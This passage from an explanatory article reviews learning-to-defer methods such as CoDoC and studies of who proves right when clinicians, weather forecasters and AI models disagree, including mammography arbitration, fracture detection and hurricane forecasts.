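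They also propose a faster surrogate. When the person is right, it doesn't penalise the classifier for failing to learn the case, as long as the system defers. On 1,000 simulated cases for which the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the results on new data were:

| Method | Error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Exact method | 11.2% |
| New surrogate | 17.8% |
| Best earlier method | 21.4% |

The advantage was much smaller on real data, which included photographs, hate speech, chest X-rays and predictions of reoffending, and the new surrogate was about as good as the best earlier method on each task. It also lacked a proof of consistency. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), later surrogates are guaranteed both to be consistent and to find a perfect pair when one exists, if costs are constant.

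Joint training may leave the classifier very inaccurate on the cases deferred to the person, so its answers there are of little use as a second opinion. A hospital that logged those answers would also collect many disagreements on cases the model was never trained to get right.

### CoDoC, a rule around a locked model

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic model, because regulators approved a fixed version or the manufacturer keeps its workings private. CoDoC, developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to use it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe how it works:

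1. Collect a *tuning set* of cases outside the model's main training data. For each one, record the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the truth, such as a biopsy result.
2. Choose the score above which the model's answer counts as "disease", and a number λ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of sensitivity against specificity.
3. Sort the cases into four groups: diseased patients whom the clinicians flagged, diseased patients whom they cleared, healthy patients whom they flagged and healthy patients whom they cleared. Estimate how the scores are distributed in each group.
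4. From these four distributions, calculate the advantage of deferring at every score.
5. Find the scores at which the advantage crosses zero. Between them lies the region where deferring is better.

The model produces a score for each new patient. If the score falls in the deferral region, clinicians diagnose the patient in the usual way, without the AI. Otherwise, the model's answer stands.

The advantage in step 4 depends only on disagreements. If the model would clear a woman, deferring changes her result only if the clinicians would recall her. That change raises sensitivity if she has cancer and lowers specificity if she doesn't. If the model would recall her, deferring changes her result only if the clinicians would clear her, and the effects are reversed. The advantage is λ times the change in sensitivity plus (1 − λ) times the change in specificity.

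Suppose a tuning set has 200 women with cancer and 10,000 without, the model recalls women who score above 0.5, and λ is one half. These are the disagreements at four ranges of scores:

| Score | Model | Disagreements, cancer | Disagreements, no cancer | Effect of deferring on sensitivity | Effect on specificity | Better to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.1 | Clears | 1 | 150 | +0.5 points | −1.5 points | Model |
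| 0.3–0.4 | Clears | 6 | 100 | +3 points | −1 point | Clinicians |
| 0.6–0.7 | Recalls | 4 | 300 | −2 points | +3 points | Clinicians |
| 0.9–1 | Recalls | 10 | 20 | −5 points | +0.2 points | Model |

The deferral region is in the middle of the score range, where the model's predictions are least certain. The scores do not have to be calibrated, because the record shows how well the human and the model each did at each score. If there are 50 healthy women for every woman with cancer, weighting sensitivity and specificity equally (λ = ½) treats one missed cancer as being as bad as 50 unnecessary recalls. Choosing λ is therefore the same kind of value judgment as choosing a threshold for recall.

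### Why smoothing matters

An earlier method, threshold search, tries many boundaries for the deferral region and keeps those that give the best results on the tuning set. With few cases, many boundaries tie. Suppose only four cases matter. The clinicians alone were right at scores of 0.31 and 0.44, and the model alone was right at 0.12 and 0.78. Any region that starts between 0.12 and 0.31 and ends between 0.44 and 0.78 gets all four right. A future patient with a score of 0.7 could therefore go to the clinicians or to the model, and the tuning set gives no reason to prefer either.

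CoDoC smooths the distributions first. It replaces each case with a small bump centred on its score and adds the bumps together, so that each case also counts as evidence about nearby scores. The advantage then becomes a continuous curve with definite zero crossings. Narrow bumps reproduce the original problem and wide ones blur real differences, so Dvijotham and colleagues chose the width by testing different values on cases they had set aside.

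Smoothing made almost no difference on the large British and tuberculosis datasets. It did better than threshold search on an American mammography dataset with only 26 cancers available for tuning. A hospital with a short record is therefore more likely to benefit from smoothing than a national programme is.

### What CoDoC achieved

The British test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. The researchers developed the deferral rule on 60,755 other cases, including 1,198 cancers. They fitted it on about a fifth of these cases and used the rest to choose between versions.

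The CoDoC paper reports that deferring to the usual British double reading, including any third opinion, produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, at an equal rate of detection. It also reports 66% less work for clinicians, with readings per woman falling from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's detailed figures suggest a slightly smaller reduction in false positives. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, so the share of healthy women recalled fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, or by about a fifth. Total recalls, which include women with cancer, fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000.

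If a woman whom clinicians assess typically gets 2.1 readings, 0.7 readings per woman means clinicians would assess about a third of women. The other two-thirds would receive a result that no person had checked. The accuracy figures are a reason to think those results would be about as good as before, but they don't determine whether a screening programme may issue them.

A version that deferred to one reader needed fewer readings, only 0.15 per woman. Its specificity was higher than that of double reading (96.5% against 96.1%), but its sensitivity was lower (64.4% against 67.6%), so it would miss about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues call its accuracy superior, but this depends on how one weighs missed cancers against false positives.

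CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader in the test, including those whose opinions it had not learned from. It also deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information about age. The model recalled too many healthy women in that group. CoDoC made up for much of this but still did not outperform the human reader, because a score can only partly substitute for a feature like age.

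In the tuberculosis test, deferral added little when the AI tool was already strong. The test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where staff had to decide who needed a genetic test for the disease. Radiologists and five commercial AI tools had read all the X-rays. CoDoC raised specificity for three of the tools by 1.7 to 5 percentage points, while deferring roughly one X-ray in three or four to a radiologist. It did not significantly improve on the two strongest tools.

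To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate deferral regions and tested it on the same cases it had learned from. Even with these unfair advantages, its results for the two tools were barely better than the tools' own. No rule based only on the tools' scores could have helped much, although a rule that also used the image or the patient's history might have. A hospital can run the same check on its own record before it pays for a deferral system.

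All of these results come from simulations that combined the model's scores with opinions clinicians had given before CoDoC existed. Clinicians who received only the deferred cases would see a different mix of patients, with fewer easy images, and might read the images differently. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies, but none of CoDoC seems to have appeared by December 2026. The Aberdeen study of Mia was prospective, but two people still read every mammogram, so it did not test letting the AI read any of them alone.

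### Why one label per case is not enough

In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove that no fixed way of labeling each past case "doctor" or "model", according to who should have decided it, works in general. A resolved case contains two facts, whether the person was right and whether the model was right, and a single label can't preserve both.

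Two invented logs, each with 90 cases with identical features, illustrate the problem. When the doctor and the model are both right, the hospital writes "model" to save the doctor's time.

| | Only doctor right | Only model right | Both right | Labels | Better to follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log 1 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 30 doctor, 60 model | Doctor (90 right, against 60) |
| Log 2 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 30 doctor, 60 model | Model (60 right, against 30) |

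The two logs have the same labels, so an algorithm that sees only the labels will learn the same rule from both, and that rule will be wrong for one of them. Labeling ties "doctor" would only create the same problem in logs where the model has the advantage. In Charusaie and Samadi's general result, each of two populations has a best rule that is wrong in at most a third of its cases, while the other population's best rule is wrong in two-thirds of them.

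Leaving the ties out solves this if the model is fixed and all errors are equally serious, but the labels would still become useless when the manufacturer updated the model. If the log contains the image, both answers and the truth, the cases can be scored again with the new version.

Charusaie and Samadi also consider a limit on the person's time. Suppose a doctor can take only one case in ten. The hospital can rank the kinds of case by how much more likely the doctor is to be right than the model, and defer from the top until the doctor's time runs out. If the next kind is too common to fit into the time left, the hospital has to find the combination of kinds that makes the best use of the doctor. Charusaie and Samadi prove that this is similarly hard to the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a limited space. It becomes manageable if the rule may defer a random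 part of the borderline kind.

### Learning while the system is in use

The methods described so far learn from a finished record. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that has to learn as it goes. A language model answers a stream of questions, and the system decides which to send to human experts. It receives feedback only on the questions it sends, and only after the experts have finished. The experts have limited capacity, so the penalty for deferring depends on how busy they are. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a related situation in which the available experts change over time.

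When a system learns online, its deferral decisions determine what gets added to its record. If it stops sending a certain kind of question to the experts, it also stops learning how well they answer it, so a few unlucky expert mistakes early on can permanently stop it from deferring those questions. Online methods therefore send some cases to a person partly to learn how well people handle them.

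### Correcting an answer instead of choosing one

A person who is often wrong may still be useful if their errors follow a pattern. Suppose the true value is either +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, a model always predicts 0, and an expert always gives the truth plus 0.3. Both have a squared error of 0.09, so a rule that can only choose between them gains nothing from asking the expert. A rule that can also subtract 0.3 from the expert's answer gets the true value every time.

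*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents an online system based on this idea. In each round, the system either uses its own prediction or pays a fee for an expert's answer. Before seeing the answer, it fixes a rule that determines the correction from how far the expert disagrees with the model. In the experiments, this rule has four adjustable numbers, so it can remove a constant bias and shrink or stretch disagreements of different sizes.

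An expert may look useless at first because the system has not yet learned how to correct that expert's answers. The algorithm therefore limits the influence of early results and gives a bonus to experts whose corrected answers could still be valuable. Montreuil and colleagues compare the algorithm's total loss with that of an ideal system that is given all the relevant probabilities and uses the same kinds of correction. Under their assumptions, the excess loss over *T* rounds grows no faster than roughly √*T* log *T*, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero.

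On one artificial and three weather datasets, the method's costs were about 2% to 7% lower than those of the best of seven methods that used experts' answers without correcting them. When the researchers added the same corrections to a similar competing method, the two did equally well on three of the four datasets. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from correcting the answers rather than from choosing better when to ask. The experts were simulated sensors and other models, and the system learned the true value after every round. Human errors may be less regular, and a hospital often learns the truth only after years, or never.

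### People the system has not met

A rule learned from one group of doctors may not suit a new colleague who makes different mistakes. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) describes two earlier approaches to this problem. L2D-Pop adapts its rule to a new expert using a small set of that person's answers, and EA-L2D starts with general assumptions about how experts behave.

L2CU groups people by their typical mistakes. One group might often mistake horses for deer and trucks for cars. For each group, the method estimates how often its members confuse each pair of classes, generates extra examples of such mistakes, and trains a model that takes both the image and the person's answer as input. A new user first labels a small test set, which the system uses to assign them to a group.

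The group's model then produces the final answer, which can be right even when the person's answer and the one the system would have given alone are both wrong. No rule for choosing between those two answers can do this. The model can also change a right answer to a wrong one, so Pitawela and colleagues measure the share of a user's mistakes that it corrects and the share of right answers that it makes wrong. They report that their method is more accurate than individual users and leading rival methods on sets of photographs, news articles and medical images.

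L2CU accepts only users who do worse on the small test set than the system's basic image model. It also assumes that a person's errors depend on the true class and not on the particular case. A radiologist who misses small tumours in dense tissue but finds them elsewhere would not fit this assumption, nor would one who does better when earlier images are available.

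## Who turns out to be right when clinicians and models disagree?

The tests of CoDoC paired a model's scores with opinions that clinicians had given years earlier. Warren and colleagues instead showed clinicians the model's output, had them settle the disagreements, and compared their decisions with 39 months of follow-up.

The study began with mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. The model could not process the images of 4,354 women (because of breast implants, for example), and another 44 had unclear records. That left 45,602 women, of whom 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

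Each mammogram went through the screening process twice. In the human arm, the opinions came from the two readers who had originally examined it. In the AI arm, a model made by Google replaced the second reader. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated. One centre sent them only the cases where the two opinions differed, and the other sent every case where at least one opinion was to recall the woman. The pairs could see any earlier mammograms, the human readers' notes and, in the AI arm, boxes around the regions the model had marked as suspicious. They had practised on 100 cases that showed the model's answer and the correct one, but only one of the 22 had used AI before.

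The two arms performed almost equally well. The AI arm detected 49.2% of the cancers with a specificity of 96.8%, and the human arm detected 48.0% with a specificity of 96.5%. Arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, but the model made so many ordinary readings unnecessary that Warren and colleagues estimate a 40% fall in reading time.

Before arbitration, the AI arm had caught many more of the cancers that the original screening missed. In this table, a cancer counts as caught before arbitration if either party recommended recall.

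| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Human arm, before and after arbitration | AI arm, before and after arbitration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the original screening | 352 | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Between screenings (interval cancers) | 136 | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

Of the 136 interval cancers, 44 were flagged in the AI arm before arbitration and only 12 were still flagged afterwards. The model had flagged many women who were later diagnosed with cancer, and the readers decided not to recall most of them.

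### How many of the overruled recalls were cancer?

The model recommended recall for 3,124 women who turned out not to have cancer, and the readers correctly overruled it in 2,307 of those cases (73.8%). They also overruled it in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening.

The readers overruled a recall by the model for 2,400 women (2,307 + 93), and 93 of these women had cancer (3.9%, or about one in 26). Warren and colleagues compare the 93 cases with 8,732 arbitrations, which makes the error rate look like about 1%. The 2,400 overruled recalls are a more useful denominator, because 3,449 of the arbitrations were in the human arm, where there was no model to overrule.

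The readers were therefore right in 96% of the cases where they overruled the model. But only 1.6% of all the women in the study had cancer, so anyone who cleared women at random would usually have been right. Comparing the overruled women with those the AI arm did recall is more informative. One in 26 of the overruled women had cancer, compared with one in five of those recalled, which is a good separation. Even so, the overruled women were more than twice as likely to have cancer as the average woman in the study.

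The rounded percentages for the human arm imply that arbitration overruled about 2,390 recalls there, and that about 56 of the women involved (2.3%) had cancer. Cancer was therefore somewhat more likely when the flag that readers dismissed came from the model than when it came from a person.

Whether the readers should have recalled these women depends on how much more harmful a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall. Recalling all 2,400 would have meant 2,307 unnecessary recalls for at most 93 cancers, or about 25 per cancer, so it is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is more than 25 times as harmful. Giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight, as in the CoDoC example, implies a ratio of about 62 in this population, which would favour recalling all of them. A ratio of 20 would support the readers' decision not to recall them.

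Recall might also have found fewer than 93 cancers, because the model had often marked the wrong place. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women:

- In 24, the model's boxes marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, they marked the cancer and other regions too.
- In 4 women with more than one cancer, they marked one and missed another.
- In 36, they missed the cancer altogether.

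A clinic might still find a tumour in a woman recalled because of the wrong spot, but the readers who dismissed that spot were right about it. If we count only the 48 women in whom the model had marked a cancer, about one in 50 of the overruled recalls was correct.

### The verdict depends on the length of follow-up

Suppose the study had ended earlier, and had counted every woman without a diagnosis by then as healthy. The readers' decisions would have been the same, but their record would have looked better:

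| Cancers that count | Overruled women with cancer | Share of the 2,400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found at the original screening | 13 | 0.5% |
| Also those found before the next screening | 41 | 1.7% |
| Also those found at the next screening | 93 | 3.9% |

The shortest follow-up favours people because it counts only the cancers that people found. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 115,973 women at five screening services. The model's sensitivity was 91.3% when only screen-detected cancers were counted. When all cancers found within 39 months were counted, its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader.

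A longer follow-up has the opposite problem, because a cancer found three years later may not have been visible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers and saw no abnormality in 82 cases. In a similar review of 46 interval cancers, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed 19 as true negatives, 8 as clear misses and the rest as having minimal signs. When a reader clears an image with nothing visible on it, the log will still record an error, even though training could not have helped the reader find the cancer.

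A model might detect something in such an image that people cannot see, or it might flag the woman by luck. Where the model places its marks helps to distinguish these cases. Kelly and colleagues' model flagged 25% of the interval cancers, and it marked the correct breast in 88% of those and the precise lesion in 58%. Another commercial tool did much worse in a small group of patients, many under surveillance for high risk. According to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), it gave an intermediate or raised score to 10 of 18 interval cancers but marked a different part of the breast in 7 of the 10. Figures such as the 41.2% of interval cancers that a third system flagged in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* are hard to interpret without knowing where the system placed its marks.

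Some of the 2,307 "correct" overrules could also turn out to be wrong, because Warren and colleagues generally counted a woman as healthy after one normal follow-up mammogram. For women to whom a model had given a high score, the Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* required two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

### When two people disagree

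Radiologists dismiss many of their colleagues' flags too. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women in Norway's screening programme, where two radiologists independently score every mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). For 35,818 women (7.4%), one radiologist gave a 1 and the other a 2 or more. A consensus meeting then decided what to do.

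| Decision after the disagreement | Women | Later found to have cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 8,810 | 697 (7.9%), at the recall |
| Dismiss | 27,008 | 340 (1.3%), within two years |

The radiologist who saw nothing was right in about 97% of these disagreements, but always following that radiologist would have meant missing the 697 cancers, 23% of all the cancers the programme found at screening. When most flags are false, how often each side was right is a poor guide to whom to follow.

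The consensus meetings dismissed about 77% of the false flags, and the London readers overruled a similar share (74%) of the model's false flags. This suggests readers may treat a model's flags much as they treat a colleague's, although the two programmes differ in many ways. The cancer rates among women whose flags were dismissed (1.3% and 3.9%) are harder to compare because the Norwegian follow-up was shorter and a score of 2 means only "probably benign".

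### When an expert settles the question

Many clinical disagreements are never settled by a biopsy or other decisive test, so researchers ask another expert to adjudicate. The adjudicator's verdict is an opinion rather than a record of what happened to the patient. It often relies on the same images and notes that the first clinician used, so the two may make the same mistake.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared the output of an approved AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans. The two differed in some way on 546 scans (84%). In 340 of these, the difference concerned a nodule that could affect the patient's care. The other differences were minor, such as the size of a nodule that needed no action. An experienced chest radiologist reviewed the discrepancies and agreed with the original report in all but two.

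The adjudicator sided with the radiologists in 544 of 546 disagreements, but could see which answer came from the colleague and which from the tool, and had no later scan or biopsy to go by. The reporting radiologists had also had access to the tool's output, so whenever they adopted a good suggestion from it, the case became an agreement and dropped out of the count. The result is good evidence that chest radiologists think poorly of this tool's measurements, but much weaker evidence about which of the nodules mattered.

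Adjudicators are more convincing when they have information that neither the clinician nor the model had. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested seven radiologists and a commercial tool on 336 X-ray images of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. Two senior paediatric radiologists established where the fractures were, using earlier X-rays and clinical information that the seven radiologists and the tool did not have.

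In 86 cases, at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the tool, and they were right in 76 (88%). The tool had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 cases and marked one that wasn't there in the other 24. These results are for a large majority, though, and a radiologist working alone would probably be right less often when disagreeing with the tool.

The second half of the experiment supports this. After a break of at least eight weeks, the radiologists read the same images again with the tool's output. On average, each changed their verdict on about 37 images to match the tool, and 83% of those changes were right. Their accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, even though the tool alone scored only 74.8%. No comparison group read the images twice without the tool, so some of the gain may have come from the second reading. Still, although the tool was nearly always wrong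 when it disagreed with the majority, it seems to have helped individual radiologists correct many mistakes, mainly cases where they had seen fractures that weren't there.

Adjudicators sometimes prefer the model's advice. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to an American video urgent-care clinic. Before each visit, an AI system (not a language model) asked the patient roughly 25 questions and suggested a diagnosis and treatment. The doctor's final decision differed from the AI's advice in 199 visits. Across all 461 visits, expert physicians rated the AI's advice better in 20.8% and the doctor's decision better in 11.3%, with no difference in the rest. Where the ratings differed, they favored the AI about 65% of the time.

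The adjudicators knew which recommendation came from the AI. The company that makes it paid for the study, and its employees helped run the adjudication. The sample excluded 133 visits in which the system's confidence was too low for it to give full advice. However, the doctors had spoken to the patients after the AI finished its questions. Zeltzer and colleagues found that the doctors were better at adapting to new information, while the AI was better at identifying warning signs and following guidelines.

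The adjudicators also had trouble agreeing with each other. They needed a third opinion in 114 of the 199 visits where the doctor and the AI disagreed, but in only 2 of the 85 reviewed visits where the doctor and the AI agreed. When a doctor and a model disagree about a case, other doctors tend to disagree about it too, so the adjudicators' verdicts are least reliable for the cases in a disagreement record.

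### Language models in the clinic

Studies of language models depend heavily on adjudication, because the models often advise on treatment, where more than one answer may be reasonable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluates AI Consult, a language-model assistant for clinicians in Kenya. Physicians who reviewed the visits found 12.7% fewer treatment errors with the assistant than without it. But when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed poorly on whether it contained an error. Their kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

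Ratings by two language models, GPT-4.1 and o3, agreed with the physicians' ratings slightly better than the physicians' ratings agreed with each other, with agreement scores of 0.28 and 0.31. The models' ratings also showed larger reductions in treatment errors than the physicians' did, at 21.5% and 19.1%. All three sets of ratings favour the assistant, but the largest estimate of its benefit is about 1.7 times the smallest.

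If a language model adjudicated past disagreements, the record would carry that model's biases, which vary with the kind of case. Hospitals may be tempted to use models this way because they can resolve disagreements in bulk at low cost. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), no unmodified model matched the agreement between physicians on all five tasks. GPT-5 gave the highest scores of three leading models on one set of published cases, but it scored another set 15 points lower than the physicians did.

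Some studies treat the clinicians' decision as the correct answer. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* compares ChatGPT-4's radiotherapy advice for 101 patients with the decisions of a tumour board, a group of specialists who plan treatment together. The model matched the board in 76% of cases, and an independent specialist matched the board in about 90%. Because the board's decision was the standard, the model counted as wrong whenever it disagreed. Every patient received the treatment the board chose, so nobody could find out how the patients in those cases would have done on the model's advice.

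The problem is worse when clinicians have already seen the model's answer. In 102,059 virtual primary-care visits covered by *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, clinicians chose the AI's first-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time. Some may have done so because the AI suggested it, so the figure measures agreement, not accuracy.

Judging advice against a written guideline can also change who counts as right, because advice that follows the rule for a typical patient can still be wrong for a particular one. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical-care physicians reviewed a language model's advice on breathing support. They judged that 95% of the recommendations fitted the guidelines, but agreed with only 65%. In 6 of 20 cases the model had left out clinically important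 information, and in 3 its explanation contained a significant mistake.

Results for one language model may not apply to another. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* compares four systems on the same cases from a single hospital, and their accuracy in diagnosing heart failure ranged from 69.0% for DeepSeek to 86.5% for ChatGPT Plus. Disagreements between ChatGPT-4 and a tumour board are also weak evidence about the much stronger models available in December 2026, so a disagreement record should identify the system and its version.

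### Overridden medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about doses, allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Doctors often override these alerts, and Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, describe growing concern about the effect on patient safety. An override could be a dangerous mistake or a sensible response to a useless warning.

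*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of medical records for 382 alerts, of which doctors had overridden 200. Reviewers judged only 28 of the 382 to be clinically relevant, so at least 172 of the overridden alerts (86%) and at least 154 of the 182 others were irrelevant. Many of the cases in which a doctor heeded a warning were therefore probably not real successes for the software, though they appear to be.

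The researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode alerts about them, so irrelevant alerts are probably more common in this sample than among alerts in general. The reviewers also judged relevance from the records. A stronger study would have a separate group, unaware of those judgments, check whether the patients came to harm.

### What decides who wins

Who turns out to be right depends partly on who can see the earlier images. Of the 93 women with cancer whom the London readers wrongly cleared, 75.3% had earlier mammograms on file, compared with 50.5% of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. For about two-thirds of the wrongly cleared women who had earlier mammograms, the readers said those images had changed their decision. This private information is valuable, but it may have falsely reassured the readers about some of these women.

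The model has the advantage when there are no earlier images. At women's first screenings, Kelly and colleagues' model would have recalled 7.1% of women, against 11.8% for the first human reader. It also found slightly more cancers, although that difference could be due to chance. At later screenings, the model still found more cancers than the readers but also recalled more women. A deferral rule could take into account whether a screening is a woman's first.

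The model's threshold for recommending recall also changes the result. Kelly and colleagues ran the model silently at 12 sites across two screening services in late 2023 and early 2024, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. At first, it recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers suspect that the causes include newer X-ray machines and changes in the readers' habits. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

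The model separated cancers from healthy breasts about as well in this trial as in the older images. Many of its early disagreements with the readers therefore came from a badly set threshold. A hospital that built its disagreement record in those first two weeks would have learned to ignore a model that only needed its threshold adjusted.

In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most language models performed about as well as clinicians on basic cases but recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. A majority vote of clinicians determined the correct answers, so models lost points for being more cautious than that majority. Some of that caution may be a defect, but some may reflect a different tradeoff between unnecessary care and missed illness.

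The type of case also matters. In an earlier test on other children, the fracture tool had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 84.6%. Among the children with brittle bones, whose skeletons can look unusual after repeated fractures, sensitivity fell to 86.2% and specificity to 57.1% per examination. The tool's makers had not trained it specifically on such patients. Radiologists relying on a record from an ordinary emergency department would have trusted the tool far more than they should have in this clinic.

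Han, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, show how the type of case and the threshold interact. Radiologists had graded 194 suspicious breast lesions without AI, and every lesion had a tissue result. The researchers then ran a model that scores lesions from 0 to 100. Their figures give the following breakdown:

| Radiologist's suspicion | Model's score | Lesions | Malignant |
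| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | Below 35 | 60 | 10 (17%) |
| Lower | 35 or more | 16 | 7 (44%) |
| Higher | Below 35 | 41 | 8 (20%) |
| Higher | 35 or more | 77 | 63 (82%) |

In the two middle rows, where the radiologist and the model disagree, the model's score was the better guide. Lesions flagged only by the model were malignant more than twice as often as those flagged only by the radiologist. But the second row has only 16 lesions, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 67%. Lesions flagged only by the radiologist still had a 20% cancer rate, which is high enough that most doctors would want a biopsy, so a low score from the model was no reason to skip one.

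The score threshold that best separated cancers from harmless lesions was 19 when the radiologist's suspicion was lower and 63 when it was higher. Han and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same lesions they used to assess them, so they may not work as well on other lesions. The study included only lesions that someone had decided to biopsy, so it has no results for lesions that the radiologists cleared but the model would have flagged.

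## What do forecasts show, where nearly every disagreement is resolved?

Weather services can learn whether the forecaster or the model was right regardless of which forecast the public saw, whereas hospitals often find out only if someone acted on the disagreement. If a forecaster expects 30°C tomorrow and a model predicts 25°C, tomorrow's measured temperature will show which was closer. Both forecasts are dated, so anyone can check that neither was based on later information than the other. A weather service can collect thousands of resolved disagreements a year.

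### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts are probabilities, so two forecasters can disagree without either being plainly wrong. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 70%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

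Lower is better, and a forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The Brier score rewards calibration. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% for each will average 0.21, while one who always says 90% or always says 50% will average a worse 0.25. The score also rewards telling likelier events from less likely ones. A forecaster who could split the same events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and one with a 50% chance, and forecast those probabilities would average 0.17.

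Questions on which two forecasters give the same probability don't affect the difference between their scores, just as agreements cancelled out in the comparison of a doctor and a model. When they differ, the forecaster who gave the higher probability scores better if the event happens. One result is weak evidence, though, because even if 70% is exactly right, a forecast of 70% will score worse than one of 60% in three cases out of ten.

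### When weather forecasters change the guidance

Forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center start from computer model output and change it where they see fit, so their archive is a large record of overrides. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared the forecasts with what happened. In next-day forecasts of an inch or more of rain, the forecasters did 20–40% better than two American models over two decades, on a standard accuracy measure. They did 5–15% better than the main European model.

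For temperature, the researchers also sorted the overrides by how much they changed a statistical product that adjusts the American global model to local conditions. In forecasts of the daily maximum four to seven days ahead, small changes reduced the average error by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F (4.4°C) were rare, but they usually went in the right direction and reduced the error by nearly 15%.

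The size of an override is known before the outcome, so a deferral rule could use it. Here doing so wouldn't have helped, because the forecasters beat this product with small changes as well as large ones.

The forecasters did not beat the best guidance available. Meteorologists often run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and average the results to get an ensemble mean. The forecasters were more accurate than the raw European ensemble mean. A program then corrected the ensemble by keeping a running average of its past errors at each place and subtracting that average from the next forecast. The corrected ensemble was significantly more accurate than the forecasters for days five to seven. For rainfall, the forecasters tied with the best corrected ensemble.

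Novak and colleagues did not report whether the large overrides would also have beaten the corrected ensemble. The forecasters could see the European model, so some of their best changes to the American product may have come from following a better model.

### Forecasters and AI weather models

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and peak winds of each storm up to five days ahead. In 2025 it began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. In *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared that model's ensemble mean with the official human forecasts of the same storms.

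In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks slightly better than the forecasters up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them two to five days ahead, although they had one of their most accurate seasons on record there. The forecasters did better on wind strength. In the Atlantic, they beat every model 12 and 96 hours ahead and were about level with DeepMind's at other lead times. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

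The gap in track forecasts seems to have grown in 2026. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, by early September, DeepMind's model was up to 30% more accurate than the official forecast at five days. It was about as accurate as the forecasters on wind strength, where the most accurate forecasts came from a weighted blend of models that uses each model's past errors to correct its bias.

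The official forecasters see the AI models' output as they work, so these figures measure how well they override it. When DeepMind's forecast reached them in time, they would on average have predicted these tracks more accurately if they had repeated it.

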